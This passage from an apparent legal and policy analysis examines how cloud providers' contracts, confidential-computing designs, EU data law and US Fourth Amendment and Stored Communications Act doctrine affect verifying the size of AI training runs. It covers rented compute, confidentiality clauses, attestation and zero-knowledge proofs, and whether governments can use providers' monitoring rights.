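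| Meta | Its own data centres, and CoreWeave | The rented part |
| Microsoft | Its own cloud, and Nebius, IREN and Lambda | The rented part |
| OpenAI | Mainly rented, including from Microsoft, AWS, CoreWeave and Cerebras | Most of its computing |
| Anthropic | Mainly rented, including from AWS, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX | Most of its computing |

Google trains its models on its own machines. Even if its AI researchers and its cloud division have a written agreement, the same management controls both sides and can waive any clause. Alibaba, which develops models and owns a large cloud business, is in a similar position in China. In both cases there is no independent provider to do the monitoring, so a verifier would need a law or treaty provision that applied to the owner of the data centre.

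AI companies rent capacity to run finished models as well as to train new ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an earlier deal with CoreWeave would help OpenAI train more powerful models and serve more users. OpenAI uses Cerebras's machines to make its finished models respond faster. CoreWeave said its capacity would help Anthropic build and deploy its Claude models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). The passage Willison quoted from the SpaceX prospectus gives no purpose for Anthropic's capacity at SpaceX.

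That omission matters because billing records cannot show whether a customer of this size has done a training run of 10²⁶ operations. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $1.25 billion would buy 625 million chip-hours every month. A run of that size needs at least 28 million chip-hours, which Anthropic would pass in less than two days, so SpaceX would have to know how Anthropic divided the machines between training and serving.

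SpaceX is also an awkward choice of monitor because it competes with Anthropic. It was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II when it rented part of its capacity there to Anthropic. Anthropic would have good reason to keep detailed measurements of its training runs from a competitor, and enough money at stake to negotiate that protection into the contract.

A developer with both owned and rented machines, such as Meta, could also put its largest training run in its own data centres and use CoreWeave for everything else. If providers began reporting large runs on rented machines, that arrangement would become more attractive to any developer that could afford it.

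## What do confidentiality promises forbid?

A provider that knows about a customer's training run may still have no right to tell anyone. The published terms restrict disclosure separately from inspection, and usually more tightly. Privacy law, trade-secret law and European rules on foreign governments' access to data add further limits. On some machines, the provider's own staff cannot read customer content even if the contract allows them to inspect it.

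### Telling governments and other outsiders

Under section 1.4 of its customer agreement, AWS may access customer content to maintain or provide the services, but may disclose it only as necessary to comply with the law or a binding order. If an engineer repairing a fault came across an unlicensed training program, seeing it would not break AWS's promise, but voluntarily reporting it to a verifier would.

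AWS must also notify the customer of the legal requirement or order, unless notice would be unlawful. The developer in the earlier example could copy its saved training state to another company in about 75 minutes, so a warning could defeat the investigation. To investigate secretly, a government would need a law or an order that prohibited notice.

Google's main terms treat Customer Data as the customer's confidential information and allow Google to disclose it as far as legal process requires. A more detailed version, for American public bodies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft, requires Google to notify the customer promptly before disclosing anything, if it lawfully can, and to try to send the authority to the customer instead. Google must also make commercially reasonable efforts to resist or narrow a demand that it reasonably considers overbroad or disproportionate. This clause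 might require Google to resist a demand for the files of every customer with more than 1,000 chips.

Microsoft's data protection addendum of January 2024 sets out similar steps and rules out giving any third party "blanket, or unfettered access". A verifier could get an answer to a particular legal demand but not ongoing access to customers' data.

| | AWS | Google | Microsoft, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
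| What the promise protects | Customer content | Confidential information, including Customer Data | Customer data, personal data and other confidential information |
| What permits disclosure to an authority | The law or a binding order | Legal process | The customer's direction or a legal requirement |
| Notice to the customer | Where lawful | Where lawful | Where lawful, with a copy of the demand |

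If AWS wrongly disclosed a customer's content, the customer might recover little money, because the exclusions described earlier cover both lost profits and the value of the content. Customers in the European Union are better protected because their version of the agreement doesn't limit AWS's liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A deliberate disclosure that no law required might well count as wilful misconduct.

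### Is usage data confidential?

AWS's promise not to disclose covers only "Your Content", so it does not stop AWS from telling a verifier how many chip-hours a customer has used. An older AWS agreement, which a company filed with the SEC, had a separate clause on "Service Attributes", a category of usage data. The clause allowed AWS to process this data to investigate fraud, abuse or violations of the agreement, but contained no promise to keep it secret. Section 1.4 of the current agreement doesn't mention Service Attributes.

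In one case, AWS's terms expressly allow it to share usage data for a compliance check. Customers who run VMware software on its Elastic VMware Service agree that AWS may give account information, logs and other usage information to Broadcom, VMware's owner, to verify that they comply with their licences. A treaty verifier would want much the same arrangement, in which the provider hands over usage records and an outside body compares them with a limit.

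This clause covers account information as well as usage data. AWS may use account information only as its privacy notice allows, so it had a reason to ask for permission even if it was already free to share usage data. That weakens the argument, which a customer could make, that AWS would not otherwise have needed the clause. A verifier would also need some account information, since chip-hour figures are of limited use without the customer's name.

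Google's position is less clear. According to ConductAtlas, its cloud privacy notice allows it to process Service Data when responding to legal process or "an enforceable governmental request", but, as noted earlier, that notice probably doesn't cover a company's total chip-hours. Google's confidentiality clause may not protect the total either, because it excludes information that the recipient develops independently, which could describe Google's own measurements. Microsoft's 2024 promise is broader. It also covers any other data that counts as the customer's confidential information under its licence agreement, so a customer could fairly argue that it includes chip-hours.

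AWS would probably not breach its published terms by voluntarily reporting a company's chip-hours. The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy statute, may still restrict what a provider can volunteer to a government.

### Machines that AWS staff cannot read

AWS runs its modern rented machines on a design called Nitro. It now promises in its service terms that its staff have no technical means of reading or copying content on a Nitro machine, or on an encrypted disk volume attached to one (AWS, 2023). Section 1.4 has exceptions for running the service and for legal orders, but this promise has none because it describes what staff are able to do, not what they are permitted to do.

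Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that typical hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. On Nitro machines, AWS staff can only send commands from a restricted list, none of which gives access to customer data. When a fault is too subtle to diagnose this way, AWS works with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce it on separate test hardware.

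This means that much of the earlier dispute about section 1.4 makes no practical difference. If a court decided that enforcing the AUP counts as "providing" the services, AWS would have the right to open the customer's files but no way to do so on a running Nitro machine. For the same reason, AWS could not comply with a binding order to hand over the machine's memory.

The promise leaves out unencrypted disk volumes and S3, AWS's bulk storage service, where a developer might keep its training text and saved copies of its model. Section 1.4 still protects content there, but AWS could hand it over under a binding order. Customers can narrow this gap by encrypting their data with keys held outside AWS, an option introduced in 2022. If a customer then withheld the key, AWS could hand over only unreadable files.

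### What NCC Group reviewed

AWS commissioned NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine the design. In the German edition of NCC's report, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, Redford and Kuan (2023) concluded that the design fully supported all seven of AWS's claims. These include that staff cannot log in to the underlying machine, that their commands cannot reach customer content, and that the system logs every use of those commands. The design has no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections. Redford and Kuan likened the damage a malicious insider could do to a minor hardware failure, which suggests that an insider might interrupt a training job but could not copy the model.

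The review covered only the commands available to staff and the processes for creating and managing them, a narrower scope than its conclusion might suggest. It did not assess the hypervisor, the specialised Nitro cards and their software, or physical security. NCC relied mostly on interviews with AWS engineers and documents AWS supplied, and performed no practical tests. It therefore could not guarantee that the machines in AWS's data centres match the design.

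The review also contains little about AI chips. AWS claims that its operators cannot reach data that a customer sends to an AI chip, but this was not one of the seven claims. The service term probably covers such data, since the chip is part of the rented machine. AWS has introduced several generations of AI servers since the review in early 2023, so customers have to trust that the newer ones follow the same design.

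Nitro machines run only software that AWS has tested and signed, and no employee can install anything else on them. AWS could in principle sign a new version that can read memory. It would also have to change the service term, which it can do by posting new text. Nitro therefore protects customers well against curious or dishonest employees, but less well against a decision by AWS's management.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

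On a Nitro machine, the customer trusts AWS's description of its own design. Other forms of confidential computing shift most of that trust to the chipmaker. For example, some AWS machines use an AMD processor that encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key.

Nvidia extended this protection to AI chips with the H100. The main processor encrypts code and data before they cross the connection to the AI chip, which decrypts them internally. A hardware barrier stops the provider's software from reading the chip's memory. The chip can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which firmware it is running, so the customer can check the protection before sending anything.

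This mode also makes it harder to measure the size of a training run. Nvidia disables the H100's performance counters when the mode is on, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A provider would lose its most precise way of estimating utilisation and would have to rely on power draw or the customer's answers, though its billing records would be unaffected.

Protecting a large training run is harder than protecting one chip, because the chips constantly exchange data. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system would provide confidential computing across a whole rack of 72 chips. A run on 30,000 chips would fill more than 400 racks, and the developer would also have to encrypt the traffic between them. Developers may decide this isn't worth doing, particularly if they already trust the provider.

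### Personal data and the customer's instructions

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A cloud provider is normally the processor for personal data in its customer's files. Under Article 28, it may process that data only on the customer's documented instructions. The same rule covers transfers to an international organisation, and a treaty's verifier might well be one.

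The exception is for processing that EU or member state law requires. An American or Chinese statute does not qualify, so a provider that followed one could breach European law. If a provider uses the data for its own purposes, the GDPR treats it as a controller, and it needs its own legal basis for that use.

Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* applies the same principle to all Customer Data, so it also protects model weights that contain no personal data. Google may authorise its staff to access the data only as strictly necessary to follow the customer's instructions. Even if the standard instruction to monitor the services includes checking for abuse, sending a customer's files to a verifier goes well beyond it. Hiring the verifier as a subcontractor would not solve this, because subcontractors may process Customer Data only to help provide the services.

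AWS incorporates its own addendum into its service terms, so the addendum presumably prevails over the main agreement in a conflict.

Google's addendum also limits how long evidence survives. When the contract ends, the customer instructs Google to delete all the customer's remaining data. After a recovery period of up to 30 days, Google must delete the data within 180 days unless the relevant law requires Google to keep it. A verifier that arrived seven months after a developer left might find no weights or code, although Google could still have billing records for the developer.

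The GDPR's effect depends on what the verifier wants to see. Text collected from the web usually contains names and other personal details. European data-protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so the weights may be covered as well. A company's chip-hours are not personal data, though the provider might have to remove employees' names from its logs before sharing them.

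### Foreign governments and data held in Europe

Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign or international governmental access to non-personal data held in the EU, where that access would conflict with EU or national law. The article covers any non-personal data that these providers hold there, which seems broad enough to include usage data. A provider might therefore have to keep a customer's chip-hours from a foreign authority even if the customer's contract does not make them confidential.

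A foreign authority has two ways to get the data. If its demand rests on an international agreement with the EU or a member state, European law can recognise it. Negotiators could write an AI treaty to serve as that agreement. Without one, a provider facing a conflict with European law may comply only if the foreign legal system meets three conditions:

- it requires the demand to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific;
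- a court there can review the provider's objections;
- that court can take into account the interests that European law protects.

A foreign order about one developer suspected of an unlicensed run might meet these conditions. A standing duty to report every customer above a certain number of chip-hours would probably fail the first, because it isn't tied to a suspect or an infringement. Even when disclosure is allowed, the provider must hand over as little as it can. It must also tell the customer beforehand, unless the request serves law enforcement and secrecy is necessary.

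The location of the data therefore matters. A developer could train on chips in Texas and keep copies of its weights in Ireland. American authorities might easily get the usage records from Texas but face Article 32 when they asked for the weights. The article applies only where access conflicts with European or national law, and trade-secret law is one likely source of conflict.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

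American and European law both protect information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unreleased weights and training code easily qualify. The total size of a training run could also qualify, since a rival might use it to estimate how capable the next model will be.

The contract affects how strong that claim is. A developer on AWS's published terms lets AWS measure its chip-hours without getting any promise of confidentiality, so a court might doubt that the developer took reasonable steps to keep that figure secret. OpenAI's claim would be much stronger for workloads on CoreWeave's machines, because their negotiated agreement covers whatever CoreWeave learns by observation.

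Trade-secret law permits some reporting to authorities. In Europe, disclosure is lawful where EU or national law requires or allows it. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to a federal, state or local official. An AWS employee could rely on this when reporting an unlicensed run to the Commerce Department. But the Act would not clearly protect AWS as a company, and it does not list international verifiers among the officials who can receive such reports.

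The customer may also hold somebody else's secrets. A developer might train on a newspaper's archive under a licence that forbids sharing it, or on patient records from a hospital. AWS requires customers to give the necessary privacy notices and obtain consent from the people whose data they process. Google's terms for American government customers (Google, 2019) make the customer responsible for any consents Google needs to access the data. Under these clauses the customer is to blame if consent is missing, but the clauses are not a substitute for that consent.

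Sometimes the customer is itself a processor, for example when a company trains a diagnostic model for a hospital. Google's addendum then requires the company to warrant that the hospital has authorised its instructions to Google, so the company could not tell Google to send the hospital's records to a verifier unless the hospital agreed.

### Asking the customer for consent

The simplest way for a provider to avoid breaking a confidentiality promise is to ask the customer to waive it. Google's addendum already lets customers give written instructions beyond the standard ones, if Google acknowledges them. A developer could use this to have Google send the developer's training settings to a verifier every month. Microsoft's 2024 addendum also allows disclosure at the customer's direction.

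But developers that exceed a limit are the least likely to consent. A provider could make consent a condition of large rentals, as with the scans discussed earlier, but this would work only if customers could not easily find a provider that didn't require it. The largest developers have the bargaining power to refuse, as OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave suggests. Consent also lasts only as long as the contract, so a developer could give it for one run and move the next to another provider.

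The developer can consent only for itself, not for the hospital or newspaper whose data it holds. Its consent is therefore a poor basis for inspecting training data, but a much better one for counting chip-hours, in which third parties rarely have an interest.

### Releasing totals instead of records

A provider could, without naming any customers, publish figures such as the total chip-hours it sold in each country. These would help a verifier estimate how much large-scale training was possible, without revealing any customer's content.

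Totals do little to hide the usage of very large customers, though, because there are so few of them. Suppose a provider reports that its three largest customers used 170 million chip-hours between them. If two of them tell each other that they used 50 million and 48 million, they can work out that the third used 72 million. A provider with only one customer in a category would be publishing that customer's figure. Such a report could also breach the limits on statistics in CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI.

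A provider would reveal less by answering a yes-or-no question. It could certify that no customer without a licence had used more than 28 million chip-hours on the chips in the earlier examples, the minimum needed to reach 10²⁶ operations. If the certification was true, the verifier would know that nobody had done an unlicensed run of that size on this provider's machines alone. The verifier would still miss a run split between two providers, because detecting one requires the customer identities and chip-hours that totals are supposed to conceal.

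### Proving facts without revealing content

In the most ambitious approach, the developer proves claims about its training run while keeping the code, data and weights secret. This could allow the detailed workload verification that Heim and colleagues thought would otherwise require access to the code or data.

One method builds on attestation. AWS already lets customers prove to any party that a rented machine is running only trusted software. The steps for a training run might be as follows:

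1. The verifier examines a program that counts operations, and records its hash.
2. The developer runs the program alongside its training job.
3. The hardware signs a statement that this exact program is running.
4. At the end, the program signs a total, and the developer sends the verifier only the signatures and the total.

The verifier would learn the size of the run but not what the model was or how the developer trained it. The program would need to count reliably, which is difficult if the chip's performance counters are off.

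The proof also covers only the machines that took part, so the developer could leave some out. The provider's billing records could reveal this. If the developer's proofs accounted for 70 million chip-hours and the provider had billed 72 million, 2 million would be missing. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, those chips could have performed at most

2 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 7 per cent of a limit of 10²⁶. The verifier could ignore the gap if the proven total was well below the limit, and ask about it otherwise. The records of how many chips the customer had complement the proofs of what those chips did.

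Attestation depends on the hardware keeping its signing keys secret. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted such keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack could also undermine attestations from Nvidia's AI chips. It requires physical access, so a developer would find it harder to carry out on rented machines than on its own. AWS customers, for example, waive any right of physical access to its servers, so they would need AWS's help. However, a government could pressure the provider to cooperate, and one treaty partner may not trust keys that another's companies manufacture.

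A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust the hardware. It proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and a developer could use one to show that it had trained a particular model by a particular procedure. Producing the proof takes an extremely large amount of computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports taking about 15 minutes to prove a single update of a model with 10 million parameters, using 16 examples. An AI chip performs such an update in a fraction of a second. The model in the earlier example has 400 billion parameters, 40,000 times as many, and its training would involve many thousands of far larger updates.

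In 2026, customers could already buy machines that attest to the software they run, but combining attestations from tens of thousands of chips into a trustworthy total was still a research problem. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, reported on a workshop where specialists thought private reports of computing use were possible in principle. They called for more research on resisting tampering, possibly by states, and on preventing leaks of the developer's secrets. Saleh K.'s 2026 method for untrusted hardware could not yet measure a total. Zero-knowledge proofs seem to be the furthest from use at this scale.

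## Can a government use the provider's contractual rights for its own monitoring?

A customer who lets a provider inspect or record its work has made that agreement with the company, not the government. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a judge's warrant to search for evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies, so a government might hope to let providers use their contractual rights and then collect the results. It could probably get usage data this way, but probably not customer content.

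### Records shared with a company

The government's best argument for obtaining usage data is the third-party doctrine, which holds that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to somebody else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this because he took the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a man had dialled.

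A record of chip-hours is much like a bank statement. The provider produces it in the normal course of business, and the customer knows this because it pays by the hour. Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, concluded that the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect usage logs or records of how much computing a customer bought.

Courts have been less willing to apply the third-party doctrine to content. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that users could expect their emails to stay private from the government, even though the internet provider's terms allowed the provider to access them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected some business records too. Phone companies log which mast a phone connects to, and the Court held that obtaining seven days of these logs was a search because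 they reveal a great deal about a person's life and people can hardly avoid creating them.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the scene. Okello Chatrie's phone was among them because he had switched on a feature that logged the phone's position about every two minutes. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining even two hours of these records was a search. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

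Training code and model weights fit that comparison well, but chip-hours fit it badly because the customer can't edit or delete the provider's count, and the count reveals little about anyone's private life. *Chatrie* also did not overrule *Miller* and *Smith*, so the government can probably still obtain usage data without a warrant.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling will reach. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy described it as part of the slow death of the third-party doctrine. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, warned that without legislation the ruling could become the most privacy protection people get, rather than the minimum. According to William Fallon of the law firm Robinson+Cole, Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2025 that users generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google search records.

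Most developers also have a weaker claim than Chatrie because they are companies. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that companies don't have the same right to privacy as individuals. Inspectors usually need a warrant to enter business premises without consent, but an agency may demand a company's records if it has authority to investigate, the demand is reasonably definite and the records are relevant.

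Detailed power readings are a harder case than bills. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the city of Naperville, Illinois, conducted a search when its electricity meters recorded homes' consumption every 15 minutes, because the readings could show what people were doing indoors. The court found the search reasonable because the city wasn't looking for evidence of crimes, but warned that shorter intervals or easier access for the police could change the result. A workload classifier that measures power draw every second collects much finer data, and its purpose is to show what the customer is doing. A developer couldn't rely on the Naperville case directly, because a data centre isn't a home, but it would have a better argument against per-second readings than against a monthly total.

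### Does accepting the terms give up the right?

The government could also argue that the customer consented to a search by accepting the provider's terms, and some courts have agreed. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a user had consented to Microsoft's scan of their OneDrive files by accepting terms that let Microsoft access and disclose the files to enforce its rules. A Minnesota appeals court reached a similar conclusion about Dropbox in *State v. Pauli*, although the state's supreme court later upheld the result on other grounds.

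In *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights* (2024), the law professor Orin Kerr wrote that such courts treat the terms "like a rights contract". According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just Published*, the Justice Department has argued in federal appeals courts that terms of service can narrow or eliminate Fourth Amendment rights in online accounts.

Kerr argues that a government can't rely on a provider's contractual rights for its own monitoring. The Fourth Amendment gives people rights against the government, and a private contract settles only what the company may do. Kerr compares online accounts with rented cars, flats and hotel rooms. A hotel guest lets cleaners into the room, but the Supreme Court held in *Stoner v. California* (1964) that a desk clerk can't consent to a police search of it. By the same reasoning, a developer that lets Google review its project for abuse hasn't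 consented to a search by the FBI.

Several courts have taken a view close to Kerr's, including the one in *Warshak*. In *United States v. Irving* (2018), a federal court in Kansas held that a man could expect privacy in his Facebook account because Facebook's terms didn't clearly take that expectation away. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Google's statement that it "may" review users' content did not end a user's expectation of privacy against the government, but the court declined to make a rule for all terms of service, as a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy shows.

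In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), the court held that accepting terms doesn't by itself remove an expectation of privacy, but that users do consent to a search if the terms make clear that the provider will actively help the police. A passing reference to law enforcement wasn't enough to establish consent.

Under that test, the published cloud terms give the government little basis for its own monitoring. AWS rules out voluntary disclosure of content, and Google's right to review customer data resembles the wording in *Maher*. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI gives the government even less basis, since CoreWeave itself has no right to search for legal violations.

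A clause written for the purpose would be stronger. A provider could state that it will report to the Commerce Department any customer who uses more than 28 million chip-hours. A developer renting thousands of chips has lawyers who read its contracts, so it couldn't easily claim that it hadn't noticed the clause. But consent must be voluntary, and if the government required every provider to include the clause, a developer couldn't avoid it by switching providers. A court might then regard the clause as a government demand written into a contract.

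Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* for different reasons, would give contracts more weight than Kerr does. He asked whether the location records were Chatrie's property, and he treated Google's user agreement as evidence that they were, because it called them "your" information and let users edit, export or delete them. AWS's term "Your Content" would help a customer make the same argument about its code and weights. *Chatrie the Shrinking Third Party Doctrine What Data Custodians Should Watch* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) pointed out that this approach makes a company's own terms matter more to whether customer data stays protected.

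If a contract can strengthen a customer's constitutional protection, however, a new monitoring clause might weaken it. Justice Samuel Alito argued, in a part of his dissent that Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined, that Chatrie had taken the risk of disclosure, partly because Google told users it could share their location with law enforcement. The majority was unconvinced, noting that Google's prompt to switch the feature on didn't explain how the company might give the data to the government. A cloud contract that did explain this would test how much the majority's reasoning depended on that omission.

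### When the provider becomes the government's agent

If a provider searches a customer's files for its own reasons and reports what it finds, the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to the provider's search. Officials may then repeat the search without a warrant, but they may not go further than the provider did.

Courts have developed this private-search rule mostly in cases about child sexual abuse material. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter found that one of four images attached to an email matched the hash of a known image. AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened the email and all four attachments. The appeals court held that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court held that police needed a warrant to view images that Google's software had flagged but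 no employee had looked at.

Two other appeals courts have allowed officials to open flagged files without a warrant. One relied on a finding that Google's matching was reliable enough that the official learned nothing new by opening them. A workload classifier would have difficulty meeting that standard, because it raises more false alarms than hash matching, and even a correct flag doesn't show which model the customer is training. An official who opened the code would therefore learn much that the provider hadn't known.

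The provider's search also stops counting as private if the government requires or actively encourages it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to test staff for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and permitted testing in some other situations. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment to the permitted tests as well, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted railways to carry them out, and sought access to the results.

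Lower courts use several tests to decide when a company has become a government agent. Some courts consider whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own interests, and others consider whether the government compelled the search. In a 2020 case also called *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not an agent when it scanned for abuse images, because federal law required it to report the images it found but not to look for them. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), Facebook's statement that it had an independent business reason for scanning was enough to show that it was not an agent.

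Providers have an obvious business reason to count chip-hours, but no obvious one to check whether a paying customer has exceeded a treaty limit. Lu found no public sign that the leading providers examine the details of models their customers train, so if such monitoring began after a new law, a court would probably attribute it to the government.

A voluntary scheme could gradually lose its private character. Officials might first suggest a monitoring clause, then offer legal protection to providers that adopted it, and finally ask for the results. The scheme would then look much like the optional tests in *Skinner*, even if officials had never ordered a provider to monitor.

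That wouldn't necessarily make the scheme unlawful. The Court upheld the railway tests without requiring warrants because their purpose was safety, not prosecution. A government could defend workload checks on the same ground, but its defence would be weaker if it regularly passed the results to prosecutors. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court rejected a public hospital's drug tests on pregnant patients because the hospital had designed the programme with the police to gather evidence.

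A government could avoid the argument about voluntariness by requiring reports by law. Providers might then object on their own behalf, since they have Fourth Amendment rights in their business records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers without any chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that required Airbnb to hand over detailed monthly data about its listings, whether or not anyone suspected a violation.

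By contrast, the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring banks to report large cash transactions in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), partly because the banks were themselves parties to the transactions. A cloud provider is also a party to every rental of its computing power. A duty to report only the largest of these rentals, with little detail about each, would therefore resemble the banking rule more than New York's demand for Airbnb's data.

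### The Stored Communications Act

A statute may bar a provider from sharing information even where the Constitution permits it. The Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, limits what providers may disclose voluntarily (18 U.S.C. § 2702) and defines some of the terms (§ 2711). Kerr (2013) wrote in *The Next Generation Privacy Act* that the 1986 act was widely seen as outdated.

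The Act covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. Renting out AI chips seems to fit, although courts have mostly applied the Act to emails, messages and files. A landlord that leases only space and power probably falls outside it. So does a developer that trains on its own machines, because it isn't providing a service to the public.

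The Act protects the contents of communications that a provider holds for its customer, if those communications reached the provider electronically or were produced by computer processing of something that did. This covers uploaded code and training text, which arrive electronically, and model weights, which are produced by processing uploaded material. The Act defines an electronic communication to include almost any electronic transfer of data, which weakens the argument a government could make that a training dataset isn't a communication.

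Names, payment details and chip-hours are easier to classify. They count as records or other information about the customer, and the Act treats them differently depending on who receives them:

| Recipient | Records, such as chip-hours | Content, such as code and weights |
|---|---|---|
| US federal, state or local agency | Only with consent, legal process or another exception | Only with consent, legal process or another exception |
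| International body or foreign government | The Act doesn't forbid voluntary disclosure | Only with consent or another exception |

The difference arises because section 2702 forbids voluntary disclosure of records only to a "governmental entity", which section 2711 defines as a federal department or agency, a state, or a political subdivision of a state. The Act would let AWS volunteer a customer's chip-hours to an international verifier or a Chinese ministry, but not to the US Commerce Department. Other laws and the provider's contract might still forbid those first two disclosures.

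This would favour an international verifier over an American national authority, which would clearly be a governmental entity. But a customer might challenge the arrangement if the international body passed everything it received to the Commerce Department. In *Ackerman*, the court treated the National Center, a private organisation, as part of the government because Congress had given it special powers and duties. The court was interpreting the Fourth Amendment, however, and the Act's definition is narrower, so the customer might not succeed.

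An American agency must use legal process if it can't get a provider to hand over records voluntarily. With a subpoena, it can obtain a customer's name, address, means of payment, and length and type of service. For more detailed records, it generally needs a court order, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. This procedure suits a case against one developer, but not regular reports on every large customer. Congress would probably have to authorise those reports clearly, because an agency can't override the Act by regulation.

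The simplest exception is consent, which can cover both content and records. But consent to inspection by the provider isn't consent to disclosure, so a monitoring clause would have to specify who may receive the information. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), a federal judge found that YouTube's terms and privacy policy did not give it users' permission to show their private videos to Viacom.

Another exception lets a provider give content to law enforcement if the provider came across it inadvertently and it appears to concern a crime. The engineer in the earlier example, who came across an unlicensed training program during a repair, might qualify under the Act, though not under AWS's contract. A provider that scanned its machines to find such programs would have difficulty claiming that it found them inadvertently.

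A clause that lets the provider open a customer's files for treaty monitoring might also remove the Act's main protection for rented storage and processing. That protection applies only if the provider isn't authorised to access the content to provide services other than storage and processing.

Courts have interpreted this condition differently. In *Viacom*, YouTube could access private videos to remove those that infringed copyright, and the judge regarded this as part of the storage service. On that reading, a provider could check for breaches of its rules without affecting the customer's protection. In 2024 a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the protection because they were authorised to use customers' content for their own business purposes, a decision the state's supreme court then agreed to review. On the appeals court's reading, a broad monitoring clause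 would put the customer's protection at risk. Customers could still argue that content without this protection counts as "other information" about them, which the provider is not allowed to volunteer to an American agency.

### Can the government make providers report or decrypt?

Lu wrote before *Chatrie* and based much of her Fourth Amendment argument on encryption. She argued that customers who encrypt their data or use confidential computing can reasonably expect privacy even on somebody else's machines, because they have taken deliberate steps to keep others out, much like locking a briefcase.

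Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create an expectation of privacy, because it resembles writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never stopped the government from deciphering. The locked-briefcase comparison seems better for confidential computing, because even the provider is locked out. *Chatrie* makes Lu's conclusion about content less dependent on encryption, since the majority expected users to regard their stored documents as private and didn't mention any lock.

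A better reply to Lu is that the leading cases protect individuals' private lives, while most large training runs belong to companies. Lu acknowledges that training data may seem less personal than a phone's contents, but points out that it can include medical and financial records. That is a good reason to protect the data, but not to protect information about how many chips the developer used.

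Lu also considers the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information if the duty is justified and not too burdensome. Lu expects a duty to report how many chips a customer used, and on which dates, to pass this test. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring providers to judge whether a model could help hackers. Courts might review that duty more strictly because it would require an opinion the provider may have no means of forming.

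Lu's most ambitious claim is that the government can't force providers to write software that decrypts customers' data. Some courts have recognised computer code as speech, including an appeals court that considered encryption software in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Lu argues that a provider's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy, so forcing it to build a back door would make it contradict that commitment. The government would then need a compelling reason and a narrowly designed rule. She thinks a general back door would fail this test because it would expose many customers to find a few, and a determined developer could add its own encryption.

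Scholars whom Lu cites reply that purely functional code isn't protected speech. This seems the more natural view of a decryption tool inside a data centre, because the tool communicates no idea to anyone. Since 1994, federal law has also required telephone companies to make court-authorised wiretaps possible on their networks, which is hard to reconcile with a general right not to build surveillance tools. But the law doesn't require a company to decrypt messages if it lacks the key, so it is a weak precedent for breaking confidential computing.

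Legislators could avoid the question by regulating what providers may rent out. A law could, for example, prohibit anyone from renting out more than 10,000 chips in confidential mode unless the customer supplied a signed total of its computation. The provider would then have to refuse customers who didn't supply one, but wouldn't have to write any decryption software.

Lu recommends limiting reports to objective usage figures and using technology that proves compliance without revealing content. She admits that the less regulators learn, the less useful a scheme becomes. As with workload classification, this is less of a problem for a limit on the size of training runs than for a rule about what a model can do.

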